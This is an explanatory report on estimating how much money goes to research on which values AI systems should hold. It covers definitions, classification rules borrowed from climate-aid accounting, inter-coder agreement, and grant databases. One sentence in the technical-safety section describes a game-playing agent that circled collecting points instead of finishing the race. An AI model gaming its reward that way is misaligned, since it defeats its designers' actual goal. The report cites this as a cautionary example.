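# How much is spent on research into the values AI should hold

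## What is research on AI values, and why count the money spent on it?

Values research is the study of which values an artificial intelligence (AI) system should hold, whose values those should be, and how people should decide on them and write them down. It is part of AI alignment, a wider field that aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Philosophers, political theorists, social scientists and computer scientists work on it. Companies, foundations and governments fund their work, but nobody appears to have published a total.

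In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divided the alignment problem into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to build in. Values research is work on the normative part. Much AI spending goes to neither part, but to making systems more capable.

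### One conversation, three questions

Suppose a woman's father is unconscious in intensive care, and she asks a chatbot whether the family should agree to end his treatment.

Whether the chatbot can answer well is a question of capabilities. A good answer takes medical knowledge, some grasp of the law, and the ability to explain a prognosis clearly to a frightened person. Researchers can test these abilities. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts…* examined written explanations of end-of-life care for families of patients in intensive care, and found that AI drafts revised by physicians were associated with higher ratings. Capabilities spending funds work that makes AI systems able to do more. It covers research staff, computing power for training and, on wider definitions, data centres.

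Technical safety research studies whether the chatbot reliably does what its designers intended. Suppose the company wants it to explain the options, send the family back to the medical team with better questions, and never press for a decision. Researchers would study whether it does this every time, even with someone who begs for a straight answer, and whether the company could tell if it did not. Systems can go wrong even with simple goals. Gabriel describes how an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Technical safety research would be just as useful to a company that wanted its chatbot to give blunt recommendations.

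Values research is about what the chatbot should do in the first place and who should decide that. The chatbot could recommend a course of action or refuse to. It could give most weight to what the father once said he wanted, to his chance of recovery, to his suffering, or to the next patient who needs the bed. The company could decide alone, or doctors, legislators or the public could have a say. Perfect medical knowledge and perfect reliability would not settle any of these questions.

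Doctors have no agreed ranking of values for AI to adopt. Medical ethics commonly works with four principles, which it deliberately leaves unranked: respect the patient's wishes, act in the patient's interest, avoid harm, and be fair to everyone. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which these principles conflict and two recommendations are both medically reasonable. They gave the cases to 25 physicians and to 12 language models, the systems behind chatbots, running each case ten times per model. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. For 11 of the 12 models, the typical case produced the same answer all ten times, and a model's answers were no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the physicians.

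Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to each principle, and most models fell within the physicians' range. This estimate is less certain than the finding about consistency, because it depends on labels, and physicians who labelled the cases independently agreed only 59% of the time on which principles a recommendation served. The consistency finding means that a chatbot can give the same advice as many good doctors and still change medicine, because it gives that advice to every family that asks.

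Switching to another company's chatbot may not change the advice much. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short dilemmas and found that pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. Only Llama-3-8B, a small model, differed significantly from the others in how often it approved a proposed action. It did so in 17% of runs, compared with 39% to 44% for the rest. The study had no answer key, so it doesn't show what the models should recommend.

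There are several ways to design for disagreement. Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three:

- The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The daughter would hear the case for continuing and the case for stopping. The risk is false balance, if the designers draw the range badly.
- The model adapts to a stated perspective, so that a family could ask for advice in keeping with its religion.
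- The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, so would the model's replies, which would match the profession as a whole and leave the advice to any one family partly to chance.

Choosing among these designs is itself a decision about values, and better engineering will not make it.

Technical and normative questions are harder to separate than the example suggests. Some engineers hope to solve the technical problem first and add whatever values people prefer later. Gabriel doubts that this will work, because the way a system is built may limit which values it can be given. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, resembles moral theories on which people should maximise the good. It is much less clear how to make such a system respect a right that no amount of benefit to others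 may override. Besides the problem of choosing a target, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises the problems of finding out what people want and keeping up when the target changes.

The distinction still helps in deciding which spending to count. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, or on a written list of principles that they call a constitution. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats both as ways of putting norms into a system, which do not settle what the norms should be. On that reasoning, spending on values research includes the salary of the person who decides what a constitution should require in a case like the father's, but not the computing bill for training a model on the finished text.

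### Narrow and ambitious alignment

The amount of values research needed depends on how much alignment is meant to achieve. Narrow alignment means that an AI system follows its user's instructions. Ambitious alignment means that it acts on good values, including when the instructions don't cover a situation or the user asks for something bad.

There are steps in between. Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could follow: what a person says, what she means, what her choices reveal about her preferences, what she would prefer if she were better informed, what is in her interest, and what is morally right. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, uses four levels: instructions, intentions, preferences and values. If the daughter tells the chatbot to draft a letter consenting to the end of treatment, a system that only follows instructions drafts it. One that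 attends to her intentions might notice that she has misread the hospital's form. One that acts on values would also have to consider her father, who is not part of the conversation.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the line in a slightly different place. His undated essay on the website Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, uses "narrow" for a system that learns a person's immediate aims, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An "ambitious" system would learn what she wants for the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after her death. Christiano thought that narrow learning would be more useful than it first appears. An assistant could learn that its user wants to stay in control of her machines, or to understand her own wishes better, and help with that without any theory of the good. If he is right, much of the research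 on values can be done later.

Even if a system learns from human behaviour, someone has to choose whose behaviour it learns from. Gabriel asks whether it should learn from everyone, or from everyone except the cruel and the fanatical. He adds that a system can be safe and reliable and still be far from what is best.

Customers have a reason to pay for narrow alignment first. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. A customer notices when a chatbot ignores her instructions, and she gets the whole benefit when it obeys. Much of the benefit of good values goes to people who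 aren't the customer, here the father and the patient waiting for his bed. This is the beginning of a public-goods argument, but it is an inference from incentives. Korinek and Balwit did not measure what customers will pay, and some buyers, such as hospitals, surely care how a chatbot talks to the relatives of the dying.

### Societal alignment research

Societal alignment research aims to make AI systems fit the interests and institutions of a whole society, not just the wishes of a single user or developer. In one example from Korinek and Balwit, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. It succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply and the developer changes nothing. This is a failure of societal alignment rather than direct alignment, because the system did what its operator wanted.

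*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Any of them may gain at another's expense. For example, a user can use an assistant to dominate other people, and society can make unfair demands of the user.

Societal alignment research and values research partly overlap. Korinek and Balwit say that social alignment requires both enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and designing new norms for AI systems themselves. Designing new norms is values research because it requires deciding whose welfare counts and how to weigh it. Research on enforcing existing norms mostly falls outside values research because it takes the values as given, as a study of how to fine a company for breaking a privacy law does with privacy. Some values research also has little to do with society as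 a whole, such as research on whether a chatbot should go along with a lonely user's wishes or look after his interests.

Some scholars would put the societal question first. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that the split into technical and normative problems deals mainly with a system's objectives. It calls for systems that people can contest and correct as their understanding of their own values changes. Anyone who accepts this view will count more projects as research on AI values and get a larger total.

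### Who pays

AI companies pay staff to research AI values. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, among others.

Foundations and private donors make grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest AI safety donor. Values research can be a small part of a donor's plans. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists "positive moralities" among his priorities, alongside data-centre certification, liability laws and off-switches.

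Governments pay through research programmes and public institutes. The European Union has promised €20 billion for AI in general over the decade to 2030, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*.

Some money is hard to assign to one group. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but its wealth is a large stake in the company OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but its Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, and Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers.

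### Who uses funding counts

Donors use counts of spending to look for gaps. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, called the character of AI models one of the most important and most neglected factors in how the arrival of superintelligence goes. Whether it is neglected depends partly on how much is spent on it, which donors cannot check without a count. Literature reviews give some support to the claim that it is neglected. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found an emphasis on the technical side, and *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found comparatively little work on the values of whole populations. But a topic's share of papers is a poor guide to its share of spending, because philosophical work costs far less than experiments that need a cluster of processors.

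People also count spending to recruit donors. The European AI & Society Fund wanted to draw more philanthropies into the field, so it surveyed its grantees and interviewed foundations outside its partnership for *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*

Researchers use estimates of spending when they choose what to work on. A 2023 forum post, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* (AIS is AI safety), compared an estimate of about $300 million spent on AI safety in 2022 with roughly $1 billion a year spent on preventing biological catastrophes. Its author wanted to know how far AI safety spending would have to rise before a talented person with some advantage in biology should work on preventing biological catastrophes instead. The figures are long out of date, but people still choose between problems by weighing how important and tractable each one is and how much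 money already goes to it.

Critics use counts to test what companies and governments say about themselves. According to a second-hand report in The Week, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. The budget for that would be large if they were salaried and small if they were only briefly consulted. The same article describes a suspicion of "ethics-washing", the hiring of philosophers for show. Payroll figures would show whether a company pays more than a handful of philosophers, though they could not prove that those philosophers have influence. In a similar test for the European AI & Society Fund, the research group Eticas compared the European Union's public spending on AI with its promise to lead in trustworthy AI.

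Existing counts of spending in this field cover AI safety as a whole. Manifund's bulletin is for people who want to get grants, donate or work in grantmaking. Its summary table lists each funder's total giving, number of grants and staff, but has no column for the subject of the research. One survey of a neighbouring field, *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024), covers projects in the United States that examine AI critically with support from major humanities funders. Some of those projects may well address what values AI should hold, but the survey's subject is critical study of AI in general.

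## How can a grant or a team be classified as values research?

Funders usually file grants under broad headings such as "AI safety" or "AI and society", and one grant may pay for a philosopher, two engineers and a conference. Anyone estimating spending on values research therefore has to decide whether each grant counts and, if so, how much of it. Written rules let others check those decisions. A narrow rule and a broad rule are both useful, because people reasonably disagree about what counts as values research.

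### The two rules

The narrow definition includes only work whose main question is what values AI should hold or how to decide them. A project has to pass two tests:

- Its stated purpose is to answer that question, or the related one of whose values to choose.
- The funder would not have paid for the project without that purpose.

The second test adapts a test for climate aid from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a donor may call climate the principal objective of a project only if the donor would not have funded the project without that objective.

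The broad definition also includes work on AI ethics and AI's effects on society if AI's values are one of the questions it covers. The project's description must mention that question, and an identifiable part of the work, such as a workshop or a researcher's post, must address it. A project does not qualify just by promising to "respect human values".

Neither definition includes technical safety research or work that makes systems more capable.

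Suppose a university wins money for a project on chatbots in hospitals. If the project aims to work out what a chatbot should say to a family that disagrees with the doctors, it meets the narrow definition. If that question is one of four topics, alongside nurses' jobs, patients' privacy and legal liability, the project meets only the broad definition, and only in part. If the project tests whether the chatbot gets drug doses right, it meets neither definition.

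For a team, the same rules apply to people's time. A philosopher at an AI company might spend three days a week working out how a chatbot should handle political arguments and two days checking whether it handles them that way. Her values share, the fraction of her cost that goes to values research, would be 0.6. Job titles are poor evidence of this share, since a lawyer who drafts principles for a model may be doing values research, while a philosopher who spends her time looking for ways to trick the model may not be.

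### Six hard boundaries

Most research on training chatbots with human ratings is about making the method cheaper or more accurate, so both counts exclude it. A project qualifies if it studies whose ratings should count or what to do when raters disagree. For example, a team that halves the number of ratings needed for training would not qualify, but a team that recruits raters in Lagos, Lima and Oslo to study how a single model should treat their disagreements would, even if both teams use the same software. Both counts also exclude the wages of people who rate answers for a commercial product, because that work is production.

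How to classify a test of moral reasoning depends on what the result is for. Testing whether a model applies a principle its developer has already chosen is technical safety research. If researchers argue about what the right answers are, or develop a way to settle them, the work meets the narrow definition. Studies that only describe the values models already have, such as Chandak and colleagues' comparison of language models with physicians, belong in the broad count. They belong in the narrow count only if their purpose is to inform a choice of values.

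Research on AI consciousness and welfare is about whether an AI system could suffer or have interests, and what people would owe it if it did. These are mostly questions about the values people should hold towards machines. They overlap with values research on a few questions, such as whether developers should build a system that wants to keep running. The narrow definition includes work on that question but excludes work on how to detect consciousness.

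Fairness and bias research is mostly about meeting a standard. A tool that screens job applicants may reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and engineers can measure and reduce that gap without asking what fairness is. But several standards of fairness conflict. One requires equal error rates for men and women, and another requires a given score to mean the same chance of success for both. When the two groups differ in how often they succeed, an imperfect tool cannot generally meet both standards. Research on which standard to use is values research. Fairness is a large field, so including all of it in the broad count would make the total much larger.

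AI governance covers laws, standards and institutions. Most of it concerns what companies may do: who pays when a system causes harm, which chips a country may export, and when a developer must report an accident. The narrow count excludes studies of these questions. It includes studies of whether a legislature, a citizens' assembly or a company should choose a chatbot's principles, because they concern who should decide an AI's values.

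General moral philosophy is the hardest case to classify. Research on how to compare the interests of present and future people may matter a great deal to someone designing an AI system, even if it never mentions AI. One way to classify it is to follow the OECD's rules for climate aid. Under those rules, a project that prepares clinics for the extra disease that climate change will bring can count as adaptation, but one that improves the same clinics' treatment of the same diseases without reference to climate change cannot. By the same reasoning, moral philosophy should be counted only if its funder or authors direct it at AI. This rule excludes some ideas that AI developers will eventually use, but without it the count would include whole philosophy departments.

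### What official statistics offer

Governments have counted research spending for decades, and using one of their categories would be convenient if it fit values research. The standard guide is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the seventh edition of a manual that dates from 1963. It divides research and development into basic research, applied research and experimental development. It also sets five criteria for what counts as research and development: the work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

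Philosophical work can also meet these criteria. An earlier edition defined research as creative and systematic work to increase knowledge, "including knowledge of man, culture and society", according to *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation of official definitions. An argument about whose values an AI should follow can be original, methodical and open to others' scrutiny without an experiment.

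The criteria are most useful for screening out spending that isn't research. A charity that teaches pensioners to use a chatbot, for example, is providing a service. Writing a constitution for a chatbot is harder to classify. Comparing possible principles, testing them on difficult cases and revising them looks like research, but adjusting the wording to suit a new product does not.

The Frascati system also sorts research by field and by socio-economic objective. Its fields include computer and information sciences, psychology, political science, law, and a group for philosophy, ethics and religion. A study of a chatbot's principles would probably be classified under philosophy if a philosopher did it and under computer science if a computer scientist did. The socio-economic objectives record what public research money is for, such as health, energy, defence or the general advancement of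 knowledge. No field or objective is specific to AI values, and the main fields do not separate AI from the rest of computing.

Statisticians had the same problem with health, information technology and biotechnology, which the manual's ordinary codes could not isolate and which its 2002 edition covered in an annex. The OECD's *Science, technology and innovation policy* explains that statisticians often had to combine several classifications or write new survey questions. Biotechnology later became an official field. For AI values, a government could search its ethics, politics and computing grants for projects about AI and apply the two rules to them, or it could ask universities directly. Until a government does one of these, anyone counting the spending has to read grant descriptions.

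### The lesson of climate aid

Climate aid offers a closer precedent, because donors give it through projects that also have other purposes. An irrigation scheme, a hospital and a road can all help people adapt to climate change. Donor governments therefore give each aid project a score called a Rio marker, after the environmental conventions associated with the 1992 Rio summit. For adaptation, the scores work like this:

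- Principal objective (2): the donor would not have funded the project without it.
- Significant objective (1): the project has other main purposes, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with adaptation as well.
- Not targeted (0): somebody examined the project and found no real adaptation aim.

A blank means that nobody has assessed the project. An estimate of spending on values research should likewise list a grant with no public description as unknown, because recording it as zero would imply that somebody had checked.

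The scores depend on a project's written purpose, regardless of its side effects. A project does not earn a 1 for obeying environmental law, and probably doesn't for planting a garden on a school roof during a refit. The equivalent for AI would be passing a university ethics review, or including a paragraph on responsible use on the last page of an engineering grant.

The Rio markers, which the OECD calls "descriptive rather than quantitative", show which projects have a climate purpose but not how much of the money serves it. Governments have to report amounts under the United Nations climate convention, and most calculate them by multiplying each project's budget by a percentage that depends on its score. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) compared the methods of 30 members. Those with fixed percentages count the full budget of principal projects, except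 Switzerland, which counts 85%. For significant projects, most count between 30% and 50% of the budget, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count all of it. A $10 million irrigation project with adaptation as a secondary aim would add $3 million to Canada's total and $10 million to Poland's.

In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) checked the scores by reading the title and description of all 5,200 aid projects that donors had marked as related to adaptation for 2012. They found that 66% of the projects did not explicitly target adaptation, and another 439 had descriptions with too little detail to judge. They accepted only one in nine of the projects that donors had marked as significant. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation-related aid, and the researchers accepted $2.35 billion.

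A percentage discount corrects for projects that are partly about adaptation, but it does little about projects that aren't about adaptation at all. Donors had marked about $2.7 billion of the $10.1 billion as principal and the other $7.4 billion as significant. Counting the significant projects at 30% to 50% would have cut the total to between $4.9 billion and $6.4 billion, which is still at least twice what Weikmans and colleagues accepted.

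Weikmans and colleagues may have been too strict, because they had only the short descriptions in a public database and some donors had fuller files. CARE's *Climate Adaptation Finance Fact or Fiction* (2021), produced with local organisations in six countries, examined far fewer projects in more detail and still called the official figures "severely overstated". According to Eco-Business' *Rich nations ‘hugely exaggerate’ climate adaptation funding for developing nations*, CARE found that 42% of the money in 112 projects was over-reported. The size of the error found depends heavily on what the assessor can read, but both reviews found a large one.

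Some of the errors probably came from honest confusion. Weikmans and colleagues found that donors often gave the adaptation mark to other environmental projects. Someone counting AI grants could easily make a similar mistake, because "alignment" appears in descriptions of both technical safety research and values research.

Incentives can also affect how work is labelled. After rich countries set a climate finance target in 2009, money for projects in which climate was not the main motive rose tenfold, while money for projects in which it was the main motive rose by 200%, according to Devex's *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects*. Part of the tenfold rise may be real, since donors may have started to build adaptation into ordinary aid. But a loose label also makes it easy to show progress towards a target. In AI, incentives could lead to either too much or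 too little work being labelled values research, since a company accused of neglecting ethics has a reason to use that label more widely, while a philosopher who applies to an AI safety fund has a reason to call her work safety research instead.

Weikmans and colleagues recommend counting only the parts of a project that serve the purpose being measured, as development banks try to do. The banks give each project an "adaptation ratio", which is much like a values share. Legal Planet's *Climate adaptation finance garbage in garbage out* (2025) harshly criticizes the ratio because it depends on what the bank intended and doesn't measure whether the project worked. The criticism about results is fair, but it applies to every measure of spending. Such shares do depend on judgement, which is a reason to publish the grounds for each one so that others can dispute them.

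Estimated shares can also differ from the usual percentages. France's main development agency first estimates each project's climate share, then works out the marker from it. Its most common share for projects with a significant climate objective is 22% for adaptation and 23% for mitigation (cutting emissions). Both are below the 30% to 50% that most governments with fixed percentages use.

When nobody can estimate the share, it is more honest to give a range than a single number. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), a methodology note for Oxfam, generally counts 30% of a significant project in its low estimate and up to 50% in its high one. Its total for 2024 is $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion, against an official $136.7 billion. Most of that gap comes from loans rather than markers, because the official figure includes loans at face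 value even though borrowers have to repay them.

### Keywords, people and language models

The easiest alternative to reading every grant is to search for keywords. A search for "values", "ethics" and "alignment" would miss a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI if it covered only titles. It would also pick up engineering papers on "value functions", which are estimates of future reward.

A study of climate aid for 2010 suggests how large such errors can be. Junghans and Harmeling searched 6,107 adaptation projects for 49 keywords and found at least one in 55% of them. According to Weikmans and colleagues, the two researchers read those projects and found that 37% had no explicit link to adaptation. Someone still has to read the candidates that a keyword search produces.

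Human coders can follow a rule about a project's main purpose, but they may apply it differently. The usual check is to have two people score the same grants separately and compare the results. Simple agreement is misleading when most grants fall outside the category, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

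Suppose two coders each read 100 AI grants. Both accept 10 as values research, both reject 80, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90 grants, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder accepts 15% of the grants. If they labeled grants at random at that rate, they would agree with probability 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. By a common rule of thumb, that is on the border between moderate and substantial agreement.

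Now suppose that one coder rejects everything, while the other accepts 10 grants. They still agree on 90 of the 100 grants. Chance agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is zero.

Kappa is a weak check on a spending total because it gives every grant equal weight, whatever its size. One disputed grant of $20 million might change the total substantially, while ten of $50,000 would hardly affect it. The ten largest projects that Weikmans and colleagues examined accounted for $1.8 billion of the $10.1 billion, and donors had scored eight of them too high. It therefore makes sense to check the largest grants twice, whatever the kappa. Weikmans and colleagues had the resources for only one round of coding, so nobody knows how closely a second coder would have matched their results.

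A language model can read far more grants than any pair of coders. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, trained one on 4,757 climate projects that Weikmans and colleagues had scored by hand. It matched the human scores 89.8% of the time, but it was much worse at recognising projects with adaptation as a significant objective than those with it as a principal objective or not at all. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, it scored 60 for significant projects, 87 for principal projects and 94 for projects with no adaptation aim. In classifying values research, this weakness would matter most, because the work that the broad definition adds is the equivalent of the significant projects.

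Borst and colleagues then tested the model on 117 projects that experts at CARE had assessed from detailed files. The experts found that donors had scored 21.8% of the projects too high, while the model's figure was 54.1%. The model had learned to imitate people who scored projects strictly from short descriptions, so its accuracy measured only how well it matched their scores.

The researchers used the gap to correct a larger estimate, in which the model had flagged 75.4% of 46,280 projects from five donors as over-reported. From the CARE sample, they calculated the share of the model's flags that the experts agreed with and the share of the experts' flags that the model matched. Dividing the first share by the second gave a correction factor of 0.426, which lowered the estimate to 32.0%. The plausible range was wide, from 19.8% to 48.3%, because the CARE sample was small.

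Newer language models may do better, but anyone counting AI grants would still need careful human scores to test them against. A sensible approach is to have a model sort thousands of grants, have two people score a sample and all the large grants from the full documents, and then use their scores to correct the model's results.

### Six grants scored

The table applies the two rules to six real programmes. The narrow share is the part of a programme's money that goes to work whose main question is AI's values. The table also shows the part that goes to work in which AI's values are one question among several. The broad share counts the first part in full and the second at 0.3, which is the lowest weight that governments commonly use for climate aid and a little above what the French agency typically finds. The scores are judgements based on each programme's purpose, and a coder with the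 full project files might change them.

| Programme | Main question (narrow share) | One question among several | Broad share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke University's moral-judgment grant, from OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Predicting people's moral judgements is largely a technical task. Deciding which judgements an AI should learn from is values research. |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | It paid teams to try out ways for the public to decide what rules AI should follow. |
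| The UK's Alignment Project | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | It exists to make AI systems do what people intend. The 0.1 is an allowance for projects that also ask what people should want. |
| London School of Economics (LSE) Global Priorities Research Group | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | It studies how to do the most good in general. Only work directed at AI's values belongs. |
| Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Whether a machine can be conscious is a different question from what it should value, though the two sometimes meet. |
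| People-First AI Fund, from the OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | It supports nonprofits and community groups, mostly for work that is not research. |

If each programme were worth $1 million, the narrow total would be $1.5 million and the broad total $1.86 million. Counting the full $1 million for every programme with any link to AI's values would repeat the climate donors' mistake and give a total of $5 million.

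Changing the discount has little effect on the broad total, which is $1.74 million at 0.2 and $2.1 million at 0.5. The classification of the Duke grant matters more. A strict coder could call it an engineering project and count none of it, while a generous one could count all of it, on the grounds that its purpose is to bring human morality into AI. Depending on that choice, the narrow total could be anywhere from $1 million to $2 million.

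Programmes differ greatly in size, so the Alignment Project, at over £27 million, is the most important one to score correctly. It would add about £0.8 million to the broad total at the share in the table, but its full budget if all "alignment" work were counted as values research. Denmark has a better method for climate programmes whose individual projects are unknown when it commits the money. It waits for the organisations that run them to report what they did, then calculates the climate share from those reports.

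## How is the money counted once it has been classified?

Once every grant and team has a values share, the rest of the count is mostly arithmetic. The arithmetic still involves choices, and some of them can multiply the total several times over. There are six steps:

1. Collect the grant records.
2. Convert every amount into one currency.
3. Divide each multi-year grant by the number of years it covers.
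4. Remove money that also appears in another record.
5. Multiply by the values share.
6. Add the research that companies do with their own staff.

For grants, steps 3 to 5 make one formula:

annual spending = sum, over all grants running that year, of (amount ÷ years) × values share × (1 − part already counted elsewhere)

### Three invented grants

Suppose a foundation gives a university $5 million over five years for a centre that studies who should decide an AI's principles. A European research council gives €1.2 million over three years to a project on AI in schools, where AI's values are one of several questions. At an invented rate of $1.10 to the euro, that is $1.32 million. A second foundation gives $800,000 for one year to a small fund for values research. The fund spends a quarter of it on its own study and passes on the rest as grants, which have their own entries in the list.

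| Grant | Amount | Years | Values share | Counted elsewhere | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | $5,000,000 | 5 | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| AI in schools | $1,320,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | $132,000 |
| Gift to the small fund | $800,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | $200,000 |
| Total | | | | | $1,332,000 |

Counting the university's whole $5 million in the first year would give a total of $5.33 million, four times the correct figure. Even if the second foundation repeated its gift to the fund, the total would then appear to fall by 94% in the second year, to $332,000, although the centre's staff and budget had not changed.

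If funders promise the same amount every year, counting each multi-year grant in full in its first year eventually gives the right annual total, because each year's new promises equal that year's share of all active grants. In a growing field, this method gives too high a total. If all grants last five years and funders double their promises every year, the total is about 2.6 times the correct amount.

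Dividing a grant evenly over its term is an approximation, because a new centre may spend little until it has hired people. If the funder publishes a payment schedule, that is better to use. If a grant starts in October, only three months of it belong to the first calendar year. Some funders don't give a fixed term. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to an AI safety fund "over three to seven years", which Manifund converts to roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. It is better to calculate with both ends of such a range than with a midpoint.

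### Collecting the records

A good grant record gives the recipient, purpose, amount, starting year and length. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, for example, lists two grants for a series of international dialogues on AI safety, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each with a term of 12, presumably months. That is enough information to put both grants into the formula.

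Few funders keep such tidy records, and the records are scattered. The largest attempt to combine them is Manifund's *Trace*, a database that draws on funders' lists, American charities' tax filings and recipients' announcements. According to *Announcing Trace*, its makers built it because existing lists were not comprehensive enough, and anyone can download all the grant data or submit corrections.

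Trace is a good starting point for counting spending on values research, but it isn't enough on its own. AI assigns most of its subject tags, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. For funders that don't report their grants, Trace includes a best guess at the total. For example, it lists $47 million in lifetime giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, but Manifund says only 9% of that is itemised. The estimate for the other 91% may be reasonable, but without grant descriptions, nobody can work out how much of it went to values research.

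Records also change after publication. In two weeks in autumn 2026, one Coefficient Giving fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because the funder had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Over a similar period, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, added seven back-dated grants to its database, and its recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. Anyone counting the money should therefore save a dated copy of each list and expect the most recent year's total to be too low.

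The main earlier count built from such records is Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. He took the grant databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and several other funds, picked out the AI safety grants, and added them up for each year from 2014 to 2024. He made separate estimates for companies and universities, which don't publish such databases. His figures are now out of date, but his method is still the obvious one to copy.

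McAleese's definition is harder to copy. He counted research on reducing risks from advanced AI, above all existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. He deliberately left out fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on jobs because he thought them less neglected. That made sense for a guide to safety funding, but nobody can estimate spending on values research by taking a percentage of his total, because the total excludes some of that research.

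When a reader asked McAleese about AI ethics work, which he had omitted, he replied that the question of which philosophical framework future AI systems should follow seemed crucial. But he guessed that most AI ethics research was about nearer-term problems. Counting values research therefore requires going back to the ethics grants and finding the ones that address the framework question.

### Promises and payments

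Money reaches a researcher in several stages, and funders may announce a figure at any of them. A pledge is the least binding stage. Climate Funds Update's *Notes and Methodology*, which explains a long-running tracker of climate funds, defines pledges to include both verbal and signed commitments. A signed grant agreement is more binding, and a disbursement is money that has left the funder's account.

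Accurate reports of a funder's giving can differ widely, depending on whether they count money committed, approved or paid out. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, but Associated Press (2025) reported that it had not said how quickly it would pay this out. In 2025 it provided about $41 million in grants, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By late September 2026, it had announced $815 million in specific commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Manifund, which cites the news site Inside Philanthropy.

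Manifund's table lists the foundation's 2025 giving as zero. This doesn't contradict the $41 million, because the table covers only AI safety. But someone who copied one figure without its scope, and another without its stage of funding, could make the foundation look like either the most or the least generous funder in the field.

Some grants are announced but never paid in full. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and withdrew one of them three days later, although the recipient had already received part of the money through an earlier grant. A much larger case was the FTX Future Fund, which began giving in February 2022 and closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimated that the fund had granted about $32 million for AI safety by August, but warned that many of those grants might not have gone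 through. Recipients had to return many of the later grants.

Cancelled funding also has to be assigned to a year. The Climate Investment Funds pay for projects through development banks, and CIF (2025) records a cancellation in the year the bank returns the money, which can be well after the decision to cancel. A count of annual research spending would be more accurate if it corrected the figures for the years in which the work was supposed to happen.

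In *The Climate Finance Files*, the campaign group ONE tries to find out how much donors actually spend. *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* therefore strongly favours disbursements (money paid out) over commitments (money promised), though the data include both. The same rule would suit AI grants, but many AI funders publish only the amount they have agreed to give. Dividing that amount by the number of years the grant covers gives an estimate of what the funder paid each year.

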